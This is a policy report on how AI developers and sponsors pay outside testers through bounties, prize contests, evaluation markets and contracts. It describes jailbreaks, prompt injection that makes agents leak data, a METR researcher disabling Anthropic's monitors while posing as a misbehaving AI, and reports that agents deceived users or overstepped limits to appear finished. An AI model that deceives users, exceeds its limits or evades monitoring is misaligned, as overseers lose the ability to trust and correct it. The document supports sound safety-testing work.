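# Paying Outsiders to Test AI Systems: Bounties, Prize Contests and Evaluation Markets

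## Why AI developers pay outsiders to test their systems

AI developers test their own models and also pay outsiders to test them. The outsiders look for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, ways around a model's safeguards, and unintended behaviour. Some work under ordinary contracts. Others respond to an open offer, which can be a reward for each flaw found, a contest with prizes, or a market in forecasts about how a model will perform. Such markets have so far mostly been proposed rather than tried. The sponsor, who funds the offer and sets its rules, can be a developer, a government body or a foundation.

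An evaluator is a person or group that tests an AI system for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. An independent evaluator is one the system's developer does not employ, though the developer may still pay them for the testing.

Critics of leaving testing to developers usually object that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, put it in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in 2025 that outside assessors may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer can lack both the data and the expertise. Developers also face new legal pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a code of practice under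 the EU's AI Act that covers outside evaluation, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute.

### What a safety evaluation tests

Safety evaluations come in three kinds: measuring a dangerous ability, looking for unsafe behaviour, and attacking a safeguard. A 2026 project by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves), included all three. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

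Evaluators measure ability by finding out what a model can do when it tries. METR and the research group Epoch set agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and the agents completed some that would take a human weeks. Such a result shows that an agent has the skill, but not whether it would misuse it. For some time, "evaluation" mostly meant this kind of measurement. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests as measurements of capabilities that may pose risks.

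Looking for unsafe behaviour means finding out what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. METR collected incidents from public reports, its own tests and private disclosures by the companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An outsider without METR's access could not have assembled the same evidence, because some of it existed only inside the companies.

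The remaining kind is an attack on a safeguard. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. More often, outsiders attack the training and filtering that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, such as questions about making biological weapons.

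### Bounties, prize contests and evaluation markets

In every type of test, the evaluator is paid for submitting a finding, which is one reported flaw or test result. Schemes differ mainly in what triggers payment.

A bounty is a posted reward for each finding that meets the sponsor's published rules. For example, OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge on biological safety.

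A prize contest is a time-limited competition in which pay depends on rank or on reaching a target first. Twitter ran one for a week in 2021, and five winners shared $7,000.

An evaluation market pays participants for accurate forecasts of how an AI system performs, or for evidence about its performance. For example, a foundation might open trading on whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak in a new model within 60 days. A biologist who thinks the safeguards are weak could buy a "yes" share for 30 cents and collect a dollar if someone finds one in time.

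### Why independent evaluators are scarce

All of these schemes draw on a small pool of outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. It mapped 519 evaluations, of which developers had done 68% internally. Outsiders did the other 165 or so, and the same organisations recur from one developer to the next. The count includes only what developers chose to disclose, so it misses some outside work.

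The organisations are small. METR, perhaps the best known, listed at least 25 technical staff in November 2026. Impala's nonprofit database entry *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* put METR's annual operating budget at about $8.2 million in 2025. In Britain, at least, the government has more people. Its AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. The American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put all of technical AI safety research, of which evaluation is only one part, at about 600 full-time workers worldwide, double the estimate for 2022.

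Part of the shortage is due to rare skills. Judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker takes a biologist who also knows how to get a model to show what it can do. Security testing has the same difficulty and can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, one in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

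Skilled testers also need enough access to the systems they test. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluations have given no access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to tell whether the company's internal safeguards are good enough. METR, which spent weeks inside Anthropic, was an exception.

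Outside testers also face legal risk. To the company, someone testing whether a chatbot will give weapons advice looks much like someone who wants that advice, and the company can close their account or sue. Software security has had longer to deal with this problem, and its disclosure schemes often protect researchers from legal action by the vendor, as Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen others noted in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Such protection is called a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules.

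The developers also hire from the same pool. The tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR technical staff at roughly $145,000 to $244,000 a year, which is good pay for a nonprofit. But METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits the group's recruiting to some degree, and she blamed "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. A bounty partly avoids this problem because it can buy a few evenings of work from a specialist who would never change jobs, though it helps much less with access.

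### From software bounties to standing programmes

Software companies had been paying outsiders to report security flaws for years before anyone proposed the same for AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) raised the idea in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether existing bounties would cover AI, whether AI vendors should offer bounties for flaws specific to AI, and whether governments, charities or other third parties could pay where vendors would not or could not, as with free software that no company owns. The last question is still useful because it separates the sponsor from the developer.

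Two years later a larger group turned the questions into a recommendation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to pilot "bias and safety bounties" because outsiders had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems, and no formal process for reporting them. It said a sponsor would have to set rates of pay for flaws of different severity, a way to judge submissions, a timetable for disclosure, and a process for fixes. It also acknowledged that the analogy with software is loose. Software bugs can usually be fixed, but an AI developer might reasonably pay for the discovery of a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, because users are better off knowing about it. The paper also warned that the bounty-hunting community "might be too small to create strong assurances".

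Twitter tried the idea in public in 2021. Users had complained the previous October that its photo-cropping model treated some people unfairly, and Twitter's own analysis supported their complaint. From 30 July to 6 August, anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies, could submit evidence of further harms under rules Twitter published at the launch. Chowdhury, then at Twitter, led the project with Jutta Williams. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reported that it was billed as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. It was actually a prize contest, because Twitter paid five selected entries. The winner received $3,500, half the total, according to the news site ForkLog.

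The winning entry in Twitter's first algorithmic bias bounty challenge showed that the model favored slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and the third-placed entry found that it favored English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reported that submissions had identified harms to groups the company's earlier work had not addressed, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. Some successful entrants had no background in machine learning.

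Critics thought the stakes were low. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* pointed out that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anybody could already have tested by posting pictures from a dummy account. The company had withheld the algorithms that order the timeline and match users to advertisements. The criticism is fair, but for $7,000 Twitter learned of biases that its own researchers had not looked for.

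Developers of large language models started slowly and mostly in private. In August 2024, Anthropic expanded its private programme on HackerOne by asking invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks, as announced in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. That December, OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to its models but announced no payments. Anthropic ran another round in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that participants also got early access to updated filters designed to block help with weapons of mass destruction.

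The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme accepted reports of some kinds of abuse but excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had none. By the summer of 2026, the two largest sponsors had moved from occasional rounds to standing programmes. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March and made its biology bounty permanent in July, while Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes reports of universal jailbreaks continuously.

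### Three problems for every scheme

A sponsor has to attract participants. Twitter's contest drew individuals, universities, start-ups and large companies from around the world, but it was a novelty that lasted a week, and it paid only the top five entrants. A lasting scheme has to pay well enough, and often enough, that people return. A new scheme also faces a cold start, meaning that it struggles to attract its first participants because it has no track record or community and has paid few rewards. If it never attracts enough people, it becomes a thin market, with too few participants to produce much information or many findings.

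The developer then has to tell good submissions from bad ones. Twitter's staff called the grading rubric the most challenging part of the exercise, since it had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to admit harms that nobody had foreseen. Several entries also reported similar harms. Software bounty programs handle this through triage, in which they first sort submissions into valid, invalid and duplicate, and provisionally grade their severity, or how much harm each finding makes possible. For AI, the severity grades are unsettled. When Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model in 2026, it noted that there was no agreed framework for describing their severity.

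Outside testing is hard to keep honest because the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad result, usually controls access to the model and often the money. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. That is too strong, given the government institutes, but it is true of most of the market. Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites minimum conditions proposed by a group called the AI Evaluator Forum, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

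METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free access to their models. It now also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though Barnes had earlier said it was open to accepting them within limits. Refusing these gifts protects METR's judgement, but it also removes a source of money for competing for staff with the companies it assesses.

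## Choosing between a bounty, a contest, a market and a paid contract

A sponsor first has to decide whether to pay for testing or only for what the testing finds. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calls these push and pull funding. Push funding, such as grants, contracts and hourly fees, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. Bounties, prize contests and evaluation markets are pull funding, which pays for verified outcomes.

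AI safety programs already use both grants and payment by results. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund gives grants for independent research and third-party evaluations. One of its calls for proposals, which closed in January 2025, covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays by results and accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they don't count as security flaws.

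### Who bears the cost of finding nothing

Suppose ten testers each spend two weeks attacking a chatbot's safeguards and none of them gets through. If the sponsor hired them for $5,000 each, it has spent $50,000 and has ten reports of what they tried. If it offered a $50,000 bounty instead, it has paid no rewards, the testers have done twenty weeks of unpaid work between them, and the sponsor may not know they tried.

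A contest can divide the risk between the sponsor and the entrants. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), a framework for government funders, distinguishes an absolute prize, for reaching a technical target, from a relative prize, for outperforming the other entrants. The sponsor of a relative prize normally has to pay someone even if the best entry is poor, although the losers still get nothing. In a market, traders who forecast badly lose money, and the sponsor usually adds a subsidy. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proves that the operator's loss is capped under its proposed design.

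The form of payment also affects who takes part. In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2006) measured people's productivity in a laboratory, then let them choose between fixed pay and variable pay, which was a piece rate, a tournament or a share of revenue, depending on the group. Output was much higher under variable pay, largely because more productive people chose it. But risk-averse people tended to prefer fixed pay, and variable pay attracted more men than women. Bounties resemble piece rates and contests resemble tournaments, so a sponsor who pays for results can expect more capable testers on average, but also to lose some capable people who don't want to risk working unpaid.

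*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 159 people who look for software security flaws in return for rewards. Of these, 147 were men, 124 were under 30, and more than half spent ten hours a week or less on the work. Of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 90 made less than $30,000 a year. One hunter thought $150,000 a year was possible but found the irregular timing of payments a problem.

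Bounty hunters also seem to fall into two groups. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's programme after it roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024. About as many new people joined each month as before, but they now included a small group who found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals go where the pay is best, while researchers who report flaws they come across by chance barely respond to higher rewards.

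A biologist with a university salary can try for a bounty and risk only some evenings, but an organisation like METR has to pay its staff every month and could not rely on rewards that might never come. Clancy and colleagues warn that paying on delivery can exclude groups that are short of cash, which may have been the most likely to succeed. They suggest milestone payments or loans. The 2026 essay *pulling on ai safety with money* proposes that investors back promising contestants in exchange for equity. That might work for prizes in the millions, but few investors would back someone pursuing a $50,000 bounty.

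### When paying for results works

Paying for results works best when the sponsor cannot predict who will succeed, can check success cheaply, and can find participants who can afford to fail without being paid. Clancy and colleagues derive the first two conditions by asking whether a funder can describe the problem, specify a solution and identify the people best able to produce it. A funder who can do all three should usually hire those people, which avoids duplicated work and having to compensate them for the risk of losing. If the funder can specify the solution but doesn't know who will find it, an absolute prize makes sense. If the funder knows the right people but not what a solution looks like, a research contract is better.

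Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a solution that is hard to specify, since a policymaker may know that AI systems are risky without being able to define a verifiably safe one. A sponsor of testing often has an easier task, because it only has to define a failure. Their framework is based on economic theory, and they leave it to future work to find out whether funders who follow it get better results.

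In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney made a similar case for funding safety research through prizes. Applicants often know more about their own chances than a funder does but can't credibly prove it, and a prize lets those who expect to succeed take the risk themselves. Delaney thinks prizes work when the winner is hard to predict, when results are easy to verify, and when publicity makes winning worth more than the prize money.

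Delaney also gives three reasons for prizes that are specific to AI. If investments grow very fast, a foundation that pays a prize later could have more than twice as much to give as one that makes grants now. By then, advanced AI may also be able to help judge the entries. And researchers who worry about how it looks to take money from AI company employees could more easily accept it as a prize, if the criteria are clear and independent judges award it. A reader objected that the investment argument works only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do, since a contestant who could also double their money in a year would value a later prize at half as much. The reader is right, so fast-growing investments are a weak reason to prefer prizes.

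Delaney thinks they are best suited to technologies for verifying how people use AI chips, because a sponsor can write detailed specifications. They are poorly suited to policy research, because its quality is a matter of judgement. AI control, the study of how to stop a misaligned AI from doing damage, falls somewhere in between. A sponsor could offer a reward for a weak supervising model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and computing budget. Delaney also cites a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a hidden trigger in a model and asked entrants to work out what it was. The sponsors could check answers easily because they already knew the trigger.

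Judging can go badly wrong when the criteria are vague. According to *pulling on ai safety with money*, XPRIZE, which runs large technology competitions, changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many competitors dropped out. Several of those who remained met the objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and XPRIZE never awarded the grand prize.

### Which instrument suits which job

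A single example proves that someone can get past a safeguard, but no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability or that a developer's safety claim is true. Most of the comparison below follows from this difference.

| Job | Bounty | Prize contest | Evaluation market | Contract or grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safeguard bypass | Best fit, since one working example is enough | Good for many attacks in a short period | Gives the odds that someone will find a bypass, but seldom the bypass itself | Useful where testers need private access |
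| Measuring a dangerous ability | Can show that a model has the ability, but not that it lacks it | Rewards the strongest performance anyone gets from the model | Gives a forecast, which a test then has to settle | Best fit, since the sponsor gets a result either way |
| Building a new test | Works for single questions that meet set criteria | Good when nobody knows which design is best | Could pay for test questions, as Hossain and colleagues propose | Best fit for tests that cost a lot to build |
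| Auditing a developer's safety claim | Can refute the claim with a counterexample | Can refute the claim within a fixed period | Shows how far traders believe the claim | Best fit, since the auditor can get records and staff interviews |

A paid contract suits measuring an ability because the sponsor can keep the tools, the number of attempts and the environment the same across models, and so compare them. A bounty is a useful addition afterwards if it pays anyone who gets the model to perform better than the hired testers did.

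The best way to buy a new test depends on how much time and money it takes to build. An expert can write one hard biology question in an evening and submit it for a reward. But hardly anyone would buy the expensive software flaws needed for EquiStamp's hacking test in the hope of winning a prize.

Audits suit a paid contract because they need more access than a sponsor can offer to the public, such as the access METR had at Anthropic. The drawback is that the developer often chooses and pays its own auditor. An open bounty reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

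Markets are the hardest option to assess because there is so little experience with them. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, traders forecast which model is better at a task and can also submit test questions. The models' answers to those questions help determine which forecasts pay. The design is supported by proofs but no trial. For now, a sponsor should treat a market as an experiment to run alongside a bounty, contest or paid contract.

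### Levermore's three types of safety bounty

In *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report, Patrick Levermore ranks three types of AI bounty by how much they might reduce catastrophic risk. Levermore counts some prize contests as bounties. The report drew on interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic, HackerOne and ARC Evals (now METR).

Levermore favours a bounty run by an independent organisation or a government. Professional evaluators would publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, and members of the public would earn rewards for showing that an available model could do more than the professionals had found. Rewards would range from $1,000 to $1 million, although Levermore expected nobody to win the largest. A trial would cost about $500,000 and take four months of staff time. The precise criteria are the main attraction because they let a sponsor offer large rewards without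 paying many of them, and they give specialists reason to think the effort is worth it.

A contest run by a developer ranks next, with a panel judging entries against broad criteria. Prizes would be no more than $10,000 each and about $50,000 in total. OpenAI tried something similar in 2022 with its ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. The prizes came to only about $7 an entry, but one researcher felt that none of the entries had given OpenAI's staff a valuable new insight. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design, and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same problem.

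Levermore ranks a private contest third. About 20 vetted testers would sign confidentiality agreements and spend a week with a developer's internal systems, competing for prizes of up to $100,000. The total cost would be about $260,000. The testers' findings would probably be more useful than those of the general public, but the testers could leak the developer's secrets.

The biology bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic later ran combine parts of all three. The developers run them and pay for answers to a fixed list of dangerous questions. In June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* described both as open only to people with relevant experience who signed confidentiality agreements. The rewards were in the tens of thousands of dollars, far below the $1 million Levermore had in mind for an independent scheme.

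Levermore also considered bounties a cheap way to find talent, at roughly $50 in rewards for each hacker registered on HackerOne. That figure understates the cost, because fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a cash reward, according to the same report. Levermore estimated that companies paid about $57 million through the platform in 2021, when it had a million registered hackers. If the 1% figure held that year, they paid at least $5,700 for each hacker who had ever earned anything.

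Levermore thought trials were fairly safe with the models of 2023 but expected the risks to grow. Testers working outside a sealed environment might send phishing emails to real people or let a model copy itself onto the internet. Those with special access might leak training details or the model itself. Levermore advised organisers to review the risks every year and stop running bounties if the risks became too great. Levermore also expected bounties to achieve less in AI than in software, because developers often cannot fix a model's flaws until the next version.

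### Objections and replies

People who compete for a reward repeat each other's work. Delaney accepts that prizes discourage people from sharing tools, early results and failed attempts, and suggests smaller prizes for partial results on condition that the winners share them. Repetition is less wasteful in testing than in research, however. If thirty people report the same weakness, the developer learns that it is easy to find, and Levermore thought developers would learn more from such patterns than from any single submission. But the 29 people who reported it too late are not paid, and some may not come back.

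The number of attempts can also make testing seem more thorough than it is. Clancy and colleagues point out that approaches with a shared assumption tend to fail together. If forty testers all copy last year's winning method, their attempts are not independent and may all miss the same flaws.

Another objection is that paying for results leaves dull but necessary work undone. When Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what bothered them, 12 mentioned menial tasks and 8 mentioned boredom. Delaney advises sponsors to choose fun problems because they attract publicity, but somebody still has to rerun the standard tests on every new version of a model. Many AI bounties also focus on traditional security and exclude bias and misinformation, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems.

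*pulling on ai safety with money* argues that people who compete for money will work on whatever the sponsor specifies. This is probably true of dull work that ends in a finding. It doesn't help with routine checks where the sponsor hopes nothing has changed, because a sponsor who receives no reports can't tell whether anyone looked. Under a contract, the sponsor can ask for a record of every attempt, so it makes more sense to use contracts for routine tests and bounties for finding unexpected problems.

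The objection about publicity is harder to answer. When a developer publicly offers a reward for drawing weapons advice out of a model, everyone learns that the model may be able to give it. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive subjects, and Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals worried that testers would share techniques that others could misuse. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced criminals would probably find such flaws anyway, so a bounty improves the chances that someone well-intentioned finds them first. Rice's argument is strongest where the developer can fix the flaw quickly, but Levermore doubted that developers could always do so with large models.

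Confidentiality agreements reduce the danger, but Levermore feared that testers would privately send developers what they would otherwise have posted online, and that the public and policymakers would see fewer examples of AI going wrong. That loss of public information is worth accepting for tests that could produce working instructions for a weapon. Clancy and colleagues likewise favour in-house teams or closely vetted contractors for security-sensitive work.

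### A decision procedure

A sponsor with more than one testing job should answer these questions separately for each. A developer about to release a model might need a contract to measure how well the model answers questions about pathogens, and a bounty to find ways around the filter meant to block those answers.

1. Would a thorough search that found nothing be a useful result? If so, pay for the work under a contract and require a record of what the testers tried.
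2. Do the testers need internal systems, company records or dangerous information? If so, use a contract, or restrict the bounty to vetted people.
3. Can an outsider check a finding quickly against a written rule? If not, use a contract, or a contest with a judging panel if the best available entry will do.
4. Is it clear who would do the job best? If so, hire them. Otherwise, make an open offer.
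5. Can the people most likely to succeed afford to fail? If not, add a stipend or pay in stages.
6. Does the sponsor need answers by a particular date? If so, run a contest. If the system will stay in use and keep changing, run a standing bounty.
7. Would a probability help with a decision, and is there an agreed way to settle the question later? If so, consider adding a small market.

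## Writing the rules: what counts, who may take part and what they may publish

People deciding whether to enter an AI bounty have little to go on except the published rules. These usually name the system to test, define which findings earn a reward, list exclusions, and set terms for entry, access, confidentiality and legal protection. OpenAI's biology bounty is a useful example because OpenAI published new terms for it in July 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. The table compares the latest terms with those of three other programmes.

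| Programme | Pays for | Does not pay for | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | Anything less, apart from small awards at OpenAI's discretion | Applicants OpenAI accepts |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | General jailbreaks | The public |
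| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | New universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers about biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary software flaws | Applicants Anthropic accepts |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of a model's parameters | Output that breaks content policy, false statements by the model | The public |

### The system in scope

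OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered a single product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) likewise covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool, so a tester who got past the model's safeguards in the ordinary chat app would not have qualified.

Developers offer the same model through many products and settings, so a report that gives only the model's name may be impossible to reproduce. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* wanted to know the version, the means of access and even the tester's location. Limiting a bounty to one product settles most of these details in advance. But real attackers can pick whichever product has the weakest safeguards, and a bounty on one product gives little information about the others.

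A standing programme also needs a rule for new models. When OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent on 9 July 2026, it moved the target to GPT-5.6 and later models but let testers continue with GPT-5.5 for another 18 days, until 27 July. Earlier applicants did not have to reapply. Anthropic gives its participants free access to whichever model is its most advanced at the time, with whatever filters are live. This keeps the testing current, though a tester could lose weeks of work when the model changes.

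### What counts as a payable finding

In July 2025, OpenAI set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 to the first tester to get all ten answered with a single prompt in a new chat. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. In April 2026, OpenAI cut the list to five biology questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. It also required that the prompt not trigger the automated moderation checks that flag forbidden requests.

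Asking five questions instead of ten makes the challenge easier. If a prompt had an 80% chance of getting a usable answer to each question, independently of the others, it would succeed on all ten in a single attempt about 11% of the time, and on all five about 33% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones. But the moderation rule makes the challenge harder, so the two rounds' success rates are not directly comparable.

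The moderation rule makes some sense because an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose their account before getting much help. But the rule could exclude a serious flaw if the alarm goes off only after the model has answered. A sponsor could offer a smaller reward for that case.

Under its 2025 and April 2026 terms, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Paying for each new technique gives testers a reason to continue after someone else has won, but Anthropic then has to decide whether two techniques are really different. It grades answers against an internal rubric and reserves "sole criteria and discretion". Publishing a full rubric for answers about biological weapons would be unwise, but a sponsor could publish one for a harmless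 subject to show testers how much detail it expects.

### Why developers pay for universal jailbreaks

A developer who paid for every bad answer from a chatbot would soon be paying for variations on the same weakness. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, excluded the content of model responses. The company wrote in the rules that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not discrete bugs, TechTarget reported. A universal jailbreak is much more like a discrete bug, because a single technique produces many bad answers and a developer who blocks it can prevent many of them at once.

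It is also closer to what a dangerous user would need. Building a weapon takes many steps, and the answer to one question seldom helps much. In its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

Universal jailbreaks are also easier to budget for. The sponsor can check each entry against a fixed list of questions, and few people will get through the whole list. The sponsor can therefore afford a large reward and doesn't have to judge thousands of screenshots of bad chatbot responses.

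A bounty restricted to universal jailbreaks might pay nothing for a narrow one with serious consequences. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable and Mythos models for all users after the US government raised concerns about a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The Decoder reported that researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak and that the ban lasted two weeks.

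Anthropic then opened a separate channel on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Breadth is only one of four factors in its draft rating scale, and Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow technique if what it produces is dangerous enough. That is a better rule for cybersecurity, where a single serious flaw in widely used software can do great damage.

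### Exclusions

Unlike its biology bounty, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and pays mainly for harm involving agents. The rules specifically exclude jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. One eligible case is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a user's agent will read it, and the text makes the agent leak the user's private information. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time.

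Google also pays for reports of hijacked agents and leaked data, but not for reports of output that breaks its content policies. Its 2023 criteria already excluded harmful answers available elsewhere online and problems Google knew about. The company later reorganised its AI rewards into eight categories because "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", as two of its staff said in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

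Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the bounty program. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

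The argument about sessions works for rude language but not for weapons advice, where the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely dealt with duplicates by requiring one technique to work on a fixed set of questions. The supply of jailbreaks may well be endless, but a developer can still learn from a bounty how much effort it takes to find one. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which suggests that it objected to the method of payment more than to the subject.

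Google's position is common. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which someone copies a company's model. When companies explained why they excluded some AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem was hard to reproduce.

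These companies are more willing to pay for flaws that threaten their own property than for flaws that might harm outsiders. This is understandable when a company funds a bounty for its own security, but it is also a good reason for governments and foundations to sponsor their own bounties.

### The dispute over scope

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argued in June 2026 that all three developers' programmes were too narrow. Its author wanted them to reward reports of almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and was not simply the user's mistake, including a model helping with weapons or trying to blackmail its user. At the time, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports. The author thought this was most likely because OpenAI's systems were already robust, but noted that outsiders could not rule out overly strict judging because OpenAI did not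 publish what it had accepted or rejected.

The essay also called the 50% rule far too strict, since a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. But OpenAI applies the rule to prompt injection, not to weapons advice. Even there, an attack with a low success rate can do a lot of harm. One that works 5% of the time would still hijack 500 agents out of 10,000. However, the threshold is less rigid than the announcement suggests, because the essay also quotes more detailed rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that they are not flukes.

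Developers do need some threshold for which reports count. Google's staff described trying to reproduce a reported flaw without knowing whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred attempts. A broad invitation to report anything harmful would produce many such cases, and someone would have to pay staff to check them.

On balance, the critics are right about serious harms and the developers about volume, so a sponsor could keep a precise rule for most rewards and add a discretionary reward for unusually dangerous findings, with published examples of what would qualify. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has such a clause, but it asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which excludes dangerous flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that such flaws could be worth paying for.

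The essay's proposal to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports is easier to adopt. A developer can describe the type of flaw, its reward and the reason for the decision without publishing the prompt. With these examples, testers would waste less time and have some evidence that the sponsor pays fairly.

### Who may take part, and with what access

For the 2025 biology bounty, OpenAI asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. It also invited people from a vetted list. By July 2026, it asked only for name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applications continuously. Anthropic also reviews applications on a rolling basis.

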